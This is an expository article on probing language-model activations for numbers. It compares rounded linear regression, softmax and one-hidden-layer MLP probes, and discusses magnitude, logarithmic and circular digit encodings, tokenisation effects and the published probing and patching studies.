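# Linear, logistic regression and one-hidden-layer MLP probes for reading numeric quantities from neural network activations

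## Probes, activations and the ways a network can lay out a number

A probe is a small model that predicts a known quantity from the internal state of a neural network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers use probes to learn what information a network contains partway through a computation, and in what form. Three kinds are standard for numbers: linear regression with its output rounded to an integer, logistic regression with one score for each possible value, and a perceptron with one hidden layer. They differ in which arrangements of numbers they can read, so a probe may fail even when the information is present.

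Much of the evidence comes from language models doing arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave additions such as "327+471=" to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They then probed its activations at the equals sign for the hundreds digit of the answer. Here the sum is 798, so the probe should return 7.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

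A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it, and each token's place in the sequence is its token position. Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so "327+471=" becomes eight tokens, the last of which is the equals sign.

The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. In the notation of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, slightly simplified, the vector at one position after layer l is

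hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the attention output and mₗ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream: the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

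In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the equals sign can therefore depend on both operands, while the activation at the last digit of 327 cannot depend on 471. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes, because rotating the whole space along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So the hundreds digit is more likely to lie along a direction that mixes thousands of entries of the vector than in any single entry, and training a probe is a way to search for that direction.

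### Training and testing a probe

A researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation at the chosen layer and position, pairs each activation with its label (7 for "327+471="), and fits the probe to these pairs without changing the model's weights. Sun and colleagues split 800 additions into 560 for training and 240 for testing, and trained a separate probe at every layer.

A probe should be judged on held-out cases. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a regression to activations with 4,096 entries for just 26 different magnitudes, and the fit was perfect at every layer (R² = 1.0, where R² is the share of the target's variance that a regression explains). With so many weights and so few points, a perfect fit provides almost no information about the network. Cacioli recognised this and checked the regression's direction by other means.

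The choice of held-out data also matters. Sun and colleagues held out additions, so every digit in the test had already appeared in training. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained on 1,800 of the integers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. This test is harder, and an ordinary classifier with a separate score for each whole number cannot pass it, because it never learns useful weights for numbers missing from the training set. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, also tested on unseen numbers, but they forced the classifier's scores to follow sine waves in the number's value, so that neighbouring numbers constrain one another.

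### The three probes, and what "linear probe" means

Write x for the activation, a vector with d entries, and ŷ for the prediction. The regression probe is

ŷ = round(w · x + b)

where w is a vector of d learned weights, b is a learned constant, and w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It produces one number, which rounding turns into an integer.

The softmax probe has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for every possible value k, and answers with the value whose score is highest:

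ŷ = argmaxₖ (wₖ · x + bₖ)

During training, the softmax function turns the scores sₖ into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and fitting the probe raises the probability of the correct value. Sun and colleagues leave out the constants bₖ.

The MLP probe puts a hidden layer in between:

ŷ = argmaxₖ [W₂ᵀ ReLU(W₁ᵀ x + b₁) + b₂]ₖ

Here W₁ is a d × m matrix of weights feeding m hidden units, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W₂ turns the m results into one score per value, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants. The superscript ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, and the subscript k selects the k-th score. Sun and colleagues set m to 512 and used ten scores, one per digit. Both operands in their data are at least 100 and the sum stays below 1,000, so the sum's hundreds digit runs from 2 to 9 and only eight digits occur as labels. Guessing blindly among these eight would score 12.5% on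 balanced data.

In the literature, "linear probe" can mean either of the first two formulas. Sun and colleagues use the term for the rounded regression. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) uses it for a regression on the logarithm of the value. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for logistic regression with T classes, which predicts the remainder of a number after division by T. Each usage is defensible, since everything before the final rounding or argmax is linear in x. But if the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, a softmax probe can easily classify them, while a regression cannot accurately recover their values. Sun and colleagues' finding that the linear probe fails on digits therefore doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues' report of near-perfect linear probes for remainders.

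### Layouts a probe may meet

In a magnitude code, a number's value, or its logarithm, increases along one direction of activation space. For example, if a network with a two-dimensional activation space stores n as n × u, where u = (0.6, 0.8), then 3 is at (1.8, 2.4) and 7 is at (4.2, 5.6). A regression probe with w = u and b = 0 returns exactly 3 and 7.

If position along the direction instead tracks the logarithm of the number, equal ratios get equal spacing. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Consecutive numbers get closer together as they grow. The gap between 7 and 8 is 0.19, while the gap between 798 and 799 is about 0.002, so an error too small to change the reading of a one-digit number can easily change that of a three-digit number. Over a narrow range, a logarithmic scale is nearly linear. The point halfway between 700 and 800 represents 748.3, close to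 the 750 of a linear scale, but the point halfway between 1 and 1,000 represents 31.6, far from the linear 500.5.

Cacioli uses this local straightness to reconcile papers that found logarithmic spacing with the "linear" result of Zhu and colleagues. But part of the disagreement is only about wording, because Zhu and colleagues fit log₂ of the number as a linear function of the activation. They chose log₂ for numerical stability, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same target.

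In a periodic code, a number, or one of its digits, is an angle on one or more circles. Levy and Geva, who found such circles in two models, place a digit t at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so 0 is at (1, 0), 7 at (−0.31, −0.95) and 8 at (0.31, −0.95). With a circle for each digit, 798 takes six coordinates: (−0.31, −0.95) for the hundreds, (0.81, −0.59) for the tens and (0.31, −0.95) for the units. On the circle 9 and 0 are neighbours, exactly as close as 7 and 8. On a line they are the two ends.

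A helix combines a line with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix applied to a list that starts with a itself and continues with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T, and they fitted this form to three language models with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a = 27 the list is

(27; −1, 0; −0.81, 0.59; −0.31, −0.95; −0.13, 0.99).

With a single period of 10, the representation reduces to an ordinary helix, on which 7 and 17 have the same position on the circle and differ only in height.

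| Layout | 7 | 8 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value along a direction | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| Logarithm (base 2) along a direction | 2.81 | 3.00 | 4.09 |
| One circle per digit (tens; units) | (1, 0; −0.31, −0.95) | (1, 0; 0.31, −0.95) | (0.81, 0.59; −0.31, −0.95) |
| Helix with period 10 | (7, −0.31, −0.95) | (8, 0.31, −0.95) | (17, −0.31, −0.95) |

These coordinates are idealised. A real activation holds much besides the number and can hold several layouts at once, so evidence for one layout is rarely evidence against another. Cacioli found that distances between number activations fit a logarithmic pattern far better than a linear one, and took this to be the dominant structure. But of the 17 test values from 10 upwards, only the number 15 doesn't end in zero. If the activations also represented the units digit as a position on a circle, that position would barely have changed across most of that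 range, so the analysis was unlikely to detect it.

### What tokenisation changes

The tokeniser determines how many positions a number occupies. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, study some models that take "347 + 231 =" as four tokens and others that take it digit by digit. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, list PaLM, early Llama versions and Qwen as using one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every string of one to three digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split longer numbers from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Some older models have single tokens only for smaller numbers, up to 361 in GPT-J and 557 in Pythia-6.9B according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, so a set of three-digit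 prompts would mix whole and split numbers.

Where to probe for a number in the prompt depends on how it is tokenized. If 327 is a single token, its full value is available at that position from the embedding onwards. Splitting it into three tokens means that no position before the final 7 can hold the full value, and even there attention must first bring in the earlier digits. Zhu and colleagues therefore read each operand at its last digit; at the "3" of "1234" they found the value 123. Levy and Geva also read at the last numeric token, and they left the earliest layers out of their averages because split numbers take several layers to assemble. Štefánik and colleagues could recover the preceding token of a split number from its last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

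Tokenisation affects which digits of the answer a probe can read. If the answer is 798, a model with one token per digit needs to produce only "7" at the equals sign and can leave the 9 and the 8 for later steps, while Llama 3 has to produce "798" as one token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, probed for all three digits of the result at the equals sign. All three were readable with high accuracy in Llama 3 8B, but only the hundreds digit was in Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, where accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer. A probe that misses the units digit in those models probably does so because the model has not computed it yet.

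Tokenisation can also affect the layout. Fu and colleagues trained small models only on addition. Softmax probes read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly when numbers spanned several tokens, but stayed near chance when every number was a single token. They argue that each three-digit piece of a long sum is itself a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages the model to learn periodic codes, whereas single-token addition does not. Models trained on ordinary text seem less sensitive to tokenisation. Levy and Geva found digit circles both in Llama 3 8B and in Mistral 7B, which splits every number into digits.

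### Three targets at one position

A probe at the equals sign can be trained to predict a number in the input, the correct result, or the number the model is about to output. The activations are the same in each case and only the labels change.

The running example separates these labels well because it is a hard sum for a model that writes from left to right. The tens digits, 2 and 7, add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. In this case they do not. In the lookahead study, Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B get this type of sum wrong, apparently because they look only one digit ahead. If the model is about to begin its answer with 8, the label is 3 for the hundreds digit of the first operand, 7 for the correct result and 8 for the model's output.

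On easy problems, the correct answer and the model's answer are nearly always the same. Gemma 2 2B got 98.6% of the additions right in the prompt format that Sun and colleagues used, so the two would differ in about three of 240 randomly chosen test cases. A probe trained to predict one would also appear to predict the other. Sun and colleagues therefore balanced their data between right and wrong answers, and Štefánik and colleagues report probe accuracy for the two groups separately.

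A probe can also seem to read a result when it is only combining the inputs. In LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues could read the value of an operand at every later position, including the end of the prompt. If the two operands are encoded along perpendicular unit vectors u and v, a regression probe with w = u + v returns their sum, whether or not the model has added them.

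## Linear regression with rounding

The regression probe, round(w · x + b), treats a number as a quantity to estimate. Fitting it means choosing w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the i-th training activation and yᵢ the number that belongs to it. The first part is the squared error. The second is the ridge penalty, an added cost, λ times the squared length of w, that keeps the weights small. This problem has an exact solution. After subtracting the averages from activations and targets, and stacking the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Fitting the probe at every layer of a model is therefore cheap.

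### What squared error estimates

Suppose that an activation is compatible with several numbers. If the probe returns c, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − c)²

Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c is the average of the numbers that occur with that activation. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give this argument for predictors of any form. A linear probe can only return a linear function of x, so it gives the closest linear approximation to this average.

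Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture density networks* that the average of several correct values need not be correct. For example, the tens digit of 327 + 471 is 9, but it would be 0 if there were a carry from the units. Two random units digits produce a carry 45% of the time. If the activation contains the operands' tens digits but nothing about the units, the probe predicts the average, 0.55 × 9 = 4.95. This rounds to 5, which is wrong with or without a carry, even though the activation contains enough information to narrow the ten possible digits to two.

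The same uncertainty does much less harm to the hundreds digit, which is 7 without a carry and 8 with one. The average is 7.45, which rounds to 7, the more likely digit. Regression handles uncertainty between neighbouring values well but does badly when the candidates are far apart on the number line.

### From R² to exact accuracy

Papers usually report R² for a regression probe. R² compares the probe's squared error with the spread of the targets, but rounding gives the correct integer only if the error is below one half. A given R² is therefore a weaker guide to exact accuracy when the numbers span a wider range.

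The conversion is a short calculation. N equally common consecutive integers have a variance of (N² − 1)/12, which is 8.25 for the digits 0 to 9 and about 83,333 for the numbers 0 to 999. A probe leaves a fraction 1 − R² of this unexplained. If its errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread for every number, the share of correct answers is

2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1, with σ² = (1 − R²)(N² − 1)/12

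where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For ten digits and R² = 0.90, σ is 0.91 and the probe is right about 42% of the time. At 0.99, σ falls to 0.29 and accuracy rises to about 92%.

| R² | Correct, 0 to 9 | Correct, 0 to 99 | Correct, 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 42% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | nearly 100% | 42% | 4% |
| 0.9999 | nearly 100% | 92% | 14% |
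| 0.999999 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 92% |

If the range is ten times wider, the unexplained share of the variance must be a hundred times smaller to keep the same accuracy after rounding. To get 90% of the numbers from 0 to 999 exactly right, a probe needs an R² of about 0.999999. Clipping readings to between 0 and 9 raises the single-digit accuracy from 42% to about 48%, because 0 and 9 can then be wrong in only one direction.

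Wallace and colleagues' *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) shows the effect of range on real data. They fitted linear regressions to the embeddings of numbers and tested them on held-out numbers from the same range. For ELMo, an early language model, the root-mean-square error was 1.20 on integers from 0 to 50 and 21.53 on integers from 0 to 999. Both errors correspond to an R² of about 0.99 if the test numbers were evenly spread, but the formula gives roughly 32% exact answers for the smaller range and 2% for the larger. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues' *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026) reported an R² of at least 0.95 for embeddings from several major providers, along with substantial noise. An R² of 0.95 on the integers from 0 to 999 would allow a typical error of about 65.

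Linear regression with rounding reads small counts accurately. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B how many times an item appeared in a passage, with answers from 1 to 9, and fitted a ridge regression to predict the count from the last token's activation after an early layer. On 300 test prompts, R² was 0.993, the mean absolute error was 0.183, and rounding gave the right count 96.0% of the time. The formula for normally distributed errors predicts about 98%. Rounded readings were also right in 96.8% to 100% of cases for character counts, list lengths and additions with a one-digit answer.

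Regression can also read values that were absent from its training data, because a straight line passes through the points in between. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) used only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15 repetitions of a word, and predicted each count with a probe fitted to the other twelve. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding, and the mean absolute error was between 0.09 and 0.25 around layers 8 to 11. The model itself answered 8 when shown ten words. For thirteen counts, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to about 82% exact readings, so a probe with an R² above 0.99 could be wrong one time in six or almost never.

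Longer counts are harder to read exactly. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave six open models sequences of identical items, fitted ridge regressions at four depths, and tested them on counts left out of training. Over the range in which a model usually counted correctly, held-out R² was between 0.94 and 0.999. The root-mean-square error ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items, and even at each model's best layer the rounded reading was exact in only 69% to 96% of cases. These figures are roughly what the formula predicts. With 50 different counts, an R² of 0.999 gives 73% exact answers and 0.94 gives 11%.

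The errors in Dai and Fan's readings were not independent, though. Errors at neighbouring counts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, so the readings drifted slowly above and below the true count. The formula is a guide to what an R² can mean, but it is better to count how many rounded readings are exactly right. The formula fails altogether when the errors come from the layout of the numbers, as they do when the numbers lie on a circle.

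### Ten digits on one circle

Suppose that an activation holds a digit k only as its position on the circle, (cos 36°k, sin 36°k), without noise. Each digit has its own position, so the activation identifies it perfectly. The best linear fit to k is

4.5 − cos(36°k) − 3.08 sin(36°k)

The coefficients follow from the usual formulas for fitting waves to evenly spaced points. The cosine coefficient is (2/10) Σ k cos(36°k) = −1, and the sine coefficient is (2/10) Σ k sin(36°k) = −3.08. The variance of the fit is (1² + 3.08²)/2 = 5.24 and the variance of the digits is 8.25, so R² is 5.24/8.25 = 0.63.

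| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.50 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.88 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 7.12 | 7.74 | 7.12 | 5.50 |

The probe outputs 3.5 for the digit 4 and 5.5 for the digit 5, and it is off by more than half a unit on every other digit. It therefore gets only 4 right if halves round up, and only 5 right if they round down. Either way, its accuracy is 10%, no better than answering 4 every time. The normal formula would have predicted 23% at this R².

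The cause is the jump from 9 back to 0, which a linear function of the two coordinates cannot fit. Around the circle, the digits rise steadily over nine steps and then drop by nine in one. The linear function is a smooth wave that rises and falls once, so it takes almost every value twice. In this fit, 1 and 3 get the same reading, as do 6 and 8.

Faster waves can account for the remaining variance. A second circle, on which each digit moves by 72° instead of 36°, has a period of 5. A third moves by 108° and a fourth by 144°. The last addition, with a period of 2, is a single coordinate that alternates between +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. In order from the 36° circle to this coordinate, the components explain fixed amounts of 5.24, 1.45, 0.76, 0.55 and 0.25, which add up to the total variance of 8.25.

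| Periods present | R² | Digits read correctly, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10, 5 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 10, 5, 3⅓ | 0.90 | 4 |
| 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ | 0.97 | 5 |
| 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½, 2 | 1 | 10 |

The counts on the right assume that halves round up. In the fourth row, every reading is off by exactly one half, so the probe gets only five of the ten digits right despite an R² of 0.97. Adding the period-2 coordinate makes the probe perfect. It then has nine coordinates and a constant, which are enough to give each of the ten digits any reading. The probe would do just as well if we shuffled the labels consistently, with every 3 called 8 and so on, so its success would not show that the network had arranged the digits in order.

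Real activations have thousands of entries and could easily hold all nine coordinates, but in practice each component must also be large enough compared with the noise. If the alternating coordinate switches between +0.02 and −0.02 instead of +1 and −1, its weight must be −25 instead of −0.5, and the probe multiplies any noise along that direction by 25. The ridge penalty also discourages weights of that size. A failed regression therefore shows only that some of the components it needs are weak or missing, and the activations may still encode the digit.

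In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, which has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, only periods 2, 5 and 10 help with the units digit. By this calculation, a linear regression on those three should reach an R² of 0.84 and round to the correct digit only for 1, 4, 5 and 8. If a model held nothing but that helix, no amount of training data would let a regression read the units digit reliably.

How well the probe works also depends on which digit it predicts. If the activations accurately encode the magnitude of a number n between 0 and 999, linear regression with rounding can recover the hundreds digit, because (n − 49.5)/100 always rounds to it (798 gives 7.485, which rounds to 7). The same encoding is useless to a linear probe for the units digit, because n explains only about 0.01% of that digit's variance over this range. The poor results that Sun and colleagues got from rounded regression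 on the hundreds digit therefore suggest that the activation at the equals sign doesn't precisely encode the magnitude of the whole sum, although a probe trained on 560 examples may have missed such an encoding.

### Logarithms for wide ranges

Predicting n itself works when the range is narrow. When the numbers run from 10 to almost 10 billion, the largest ones dominate the squared error. A 1% error on 5 billion is 50 million, which is far larger when squared than any likely error on a five-digit number, so learning to distinguish 12,000 from 90,000 would hardly improve the fit.

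Researchers usually predict log₂ n instead, so that every doubling counts equally and an error of 0.0144 means 1% for a number of any size. They also do this because a linear probe works best when its target matches how the numbers are laid out in the activations. In the distances Cacioli measured, log-magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation, while the number of digits accounted for 8% to 15%.

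Taking logarithms changes what the probe estimates. If an activation is equally compatible with 100 and 10,000, regression on the raw values returns 5,050, while regression on logarithms returns 1,000, the geometric mean. Taking logarithms also makes large numbers hard to recover exactly, because their logarithms lie very close together. Near 5 billion, an error of more than about 0.00000000014 in the logarithm gives the wrong integer after rounding. No one could expect a noisy linear readout to be that precise, so studies of large numbers count a reading as good if it falls within some percentage of the true value.

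Yuchi, Du and Eisner show in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that a high R² on a logarithmic scale can hide substantial imprecision. They fitted ridge regressions in several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers in ordinary and scientific notation. In Mistral-7B, the best layer had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. When they used the regression's predictions to decide which of two numbers was larger, accuracy fell to chance if the numbers differed by less than about 15%. A classifier trained directly on the comparison was more accurate, and much more accurate in four of the seven open models.

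The fitted direction also depended on how the numbers were written. A probe fitted to ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Fitting one probe to both notations restored the high score, so a shared direction existed, but fitting to only one notation didn't find it. On numbers in real scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%.

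As an alternative to the logarithm, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) splits the probe into a classifier for the order of magnitude and a separate part for the finer value. The classifier chose the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time for numbers that a language model was about to generate when continuing a time series.

### The experiments of Zhu, Dai and Sui

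Most later work on number probes refers to the 2024 paper by Zhu, Dai and Sui, which applied ridge regression to much larger numbers than earlier studies of language models had used. Zhu and colleagues generated 9,000 addition problems phrased as questions, 1,000 for each operand length from 2 to 10 digits, with both operands the same length. They split the problems 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, and ran them through LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

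At every layer, they fitted separate probes for the two operands and for the model's own answer. The operand probes used the activations at each operand's last digit, and the answer probe used those at the last token of the prompt. All the probes predicted log₂ of the number, with λ = 0.1. They reported R² and approximate accuracy, the share of predictions within 1% of the true value.

R² was high from the first layer on in all three models and dropped slightly in the late layers. Approximate accuracy stayed below 50% at every layer in all three models. Mistral-7B had the best scores on every measure, while LLaMA-2-13B was no better than LLaMA-2-7B. Subtraction gave similar results.

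The high R² is weak evidence that the probe reads numbers precisely, because most of the variance in the logarithms comes from the number of digits. Each extra digit adds 3.32 to a number's base-2 logarithm, which produces a variance of 73.6 across the nine lengths in the data. The variance among numbers of the same length is only 0.72. A probe that read only the number of digits would therefore have an R² of 0.99, but only about 1% of its readings would fall within 1% of the truth. Assuming normal errors, R² would have to reach about 0.999994 for half the readings to fall within 1%.

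At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe read mostly the number's length. Zhu and colleagues plotted predicted against true values and found horizontal bands, because the probe predicted nearly the same value for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, but in late layers they became noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

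Their control experiment addresses the same worry. For each problem, they drew a random third number with as many digits as the operands and trained probes to predict it from the same activations. A probe can still use length to estimate this number, but the activations contain nothing else about it because it was not in the prompt. The probes predicted the real operands consistently better, which is good evidence that the activations hold more about a number than its length. Before the second operand appeared in the prompt, probes for it did about as well as probes for the random number, as expected.

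Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a nonlinear probe would read the numbers more precisely. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units and a single output, trained on the same log₂ target, showed no clear advantage. They concluded that models encode the value of numbers linearly, or nearly so.

That conclusion is reasonable for magnitude, but the comparison provides little evidence about digits. Changing the units digit of a five-digit number changes its base-2 logarithm by at most about 0.0013. If a network is trained on the squared error of the logarithm, reading that digit barely reduces its loss, even if the activation encodes the digit clearly. So the two probes' equal scores don't rule out a precise nonlinear code for the digits alongside an approximate linear code for the size.

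### Changing the numbers inside the model

A probe may read a number that the model doesn't use in its calculation, so Zhu and colleagues also intervened on activations. They tested Mistral-7B on four-digit additions, most of which it solves.

First they used activation patching, replacing activations at chosen positions with those from a run in which the first operand was 9999. Before about layer 14, patching the operand's digits strongly changed the answer. After about layer 20, only the last token of the prompt mattered. Patching the words in between had almost no effect, although probes could read the operand's value there too.

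The details fit badly with a magnitude code. At the 7 of 5678, a probe reads the value so far, 567. If the model used that value, copying in the activation from the same position in 9999 should make it calculate with 999 instead. Doing this at layer 8 for the sum 5678 + 1234 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, which is the result of 5698 + 1234, with only the 7 replaced by a 9. The other three digits behaved the same way. The model evidently used each position for one digit and did not use the running value that the probe had found.

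The second intervention scaled the weight vector of the probe for the model's answer to length 1, then added twice this vector to the residual stream at each newly generated token. Across 1,000 test problems, it succeeded in up to 73% of cases when applied to layers 14 to 19 together. A baseline that added a scaled copy of the activation itself did far worse. Intervening on early layers produced garbled text, and intervening on late layers had no effect. Pushing in the opposite direction, towards smaller numbers, gave a similar pattern.

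Success in this experiment meant only that the model's output was larger than before. For example, changing the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6455 to 12515 counted as a success. When the added vector was exactly the one that would move the probe's reading from the old answer to a specific new one, the model still gave the old answer. So the direction influences the rough size of the output in the middle layers, but adding this vector does not set the output to a chosen number.

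### How later work revised the result

Levy and Geva repeated the targeted version on Llama 3 8B, with prompts that add 0 to a number below 1,000. Moving the activation along the regression direction produced the intended number in under 1% of cases. They also argue that a magnitude code would be poorly suited to exact arithmetic, because 1% noise may turn 120 into 121, whereas a code that represents each digit separately can tolerate that much noise.

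The model's errors support the same conclusion. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas noise in a magnitude would mostly have produced small errors.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) directly compared probes on the input embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999, using models that have a single token for each. Two were regression probes, scored by rounding their output to the nearest integer. One predicted the integer n directly, and the other computed exp(w · x + b) − 1, where subtracting 1 lets a logarithmic probe handle zero. The paper compared these with a classifier that had sine and cosine waves built into its scores. All the probes were tested on numbers missing from their training data.

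The wave-based classifier consistently beat both regressions and was nearly perfect in most models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern even though the model adds and subtracts well. Kadlčík and colleagues concluded that earlier probing had underestimated how precisely models represent numbers, and that their result contradicts the claim that models encode numbers linearly.

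"Contradicts" is too strong if the linear code is only meant to be approximate. Zhu and colleagues had already reported that their probes could not recover exact values, and had suggested a stronger nonlinear code as one possible reason. They also found evidence that a number's rough size is encoded along a direction, and that shifting the activations along it changes the size of the answer. This is compatible with precise periodic codes in the same activations. But a regression's low exact accuracy has turned out to be poor evidence that the model's representation is imprecise.

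## One logistic score per value

A regression probe has only one weight vector, so it cannot read digits from a single circle. The softmax probe has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bias bₖ for every value k. It treats the values as separate labels, so its scores don't have to follow the values' numerical order.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

For example, a probe that chooses among the values 6, 7 and 8 might give an activation the scores 1, 2 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, 11.11.

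| Value | Score | e to the score | Probability | Loss if this value is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The last column is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the correct value's probability. Training minimises its average over N examples,

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

usually with a ridge penalty added. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is the probability of that value, minus 1 if the value is the correct one. If 7 is correct in the table, a training step therefore moves w₇ towards the activation in proportion to 0.335, and moves w₆ and w₈ away from it in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090. Every example adjusts the weights of every value.

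No formula gives the best weights directly, as one does for ridge regression. But the loss is convex in the weights, so a standard optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. (If the probe can separate the training data perfectly, the weights keep growing until a penalty or an early stop holds them back.)

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two values, the probability of the first is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the first value's score minus the second's. This is binary logistic regression, which researchers use for yes-or-no targets such as whether a column produces a carry.

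### Rounding as a special case

A softmax probe can do everything that a rounded regression can. Let t = w · x + b be the output of a regression probe, and give each integer k the score

sₖ = kt − k²/2

The score for k, kt − k²/2, equals −(t − k)²/2 + t²/2. The last term is the same for every k, so the integer closest to t gets the highest score. For t = 7.4, the scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 26.4, 27.3 and 27.2, so the probe predicts 7. The softmax probe's weight vector for k is kw, and its bias is kb − k²/2.

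With weight vectors kw, the boundary between k and k + 1 lies where w · x = bₖ − bₖ₊₁, so the biases can give the boundaries any spacing as long as they increase with k. A softmax probe can therefore read the numbers 1 to 9 from activations that encode them on a logarithmic scale, with no need to take their logarithms first.

The construction needs biases. Without them, the score of digit k is k times a single quantity, so 9 scores highest whenever that quantity is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The score of an inner digit such as 4 is always a weighted average of the scores of 0 and 9, so it cannot exceed both. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves a general version of this for language models, which end in a softmax with one weight vector per word. If a word's vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them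 all), some other word is always at least as probable.

Biases remove this limit for digits on a line, because the term −k²/2 turns the row of weight vectors into a parabola, on which every point is a corner of the hull. Demeter and colleagues had argued that biases do not remove the limit, after finding very small ones in the models they tested. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, included biases in an exact test and found words that could never win in only 13 of 150 published models.

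Sun and colleagues left the biases out of their softmax probe, but this may have made little difference. If all activations have the same nonzero component c along a unit vector v perpendicular to w, the weight vector kw − (k²/(2c))v gives the same score as the weight vector kw with a bias of −k²/2. Subtracting the average activation before fitting removes that component, so the probe then needs explicit biases.

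### Training one classifier per value

A one-vs-rest probe computes one score per value using separate binary classifiers, one trained to tell 0 from every other value, one to tell 1 from every other value, and so on. At test time, the probe predicts the value whose classifier gives the highest score. The formula for the scores is the same as in the softmax probe, but each classifier is trained independently.

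Separate logistic classifiers for each digit work poorly for the middle digits when the digits lie in order on a line. Each classifier can cut the line at only one point. One cut can separate 0 or 9 from the rest, but it can't isolate 4, which has other digits on both sides. The classifier for 4 can do no better than output a probability of roughly 10% everywhere, because 10% of all digits are 4s.

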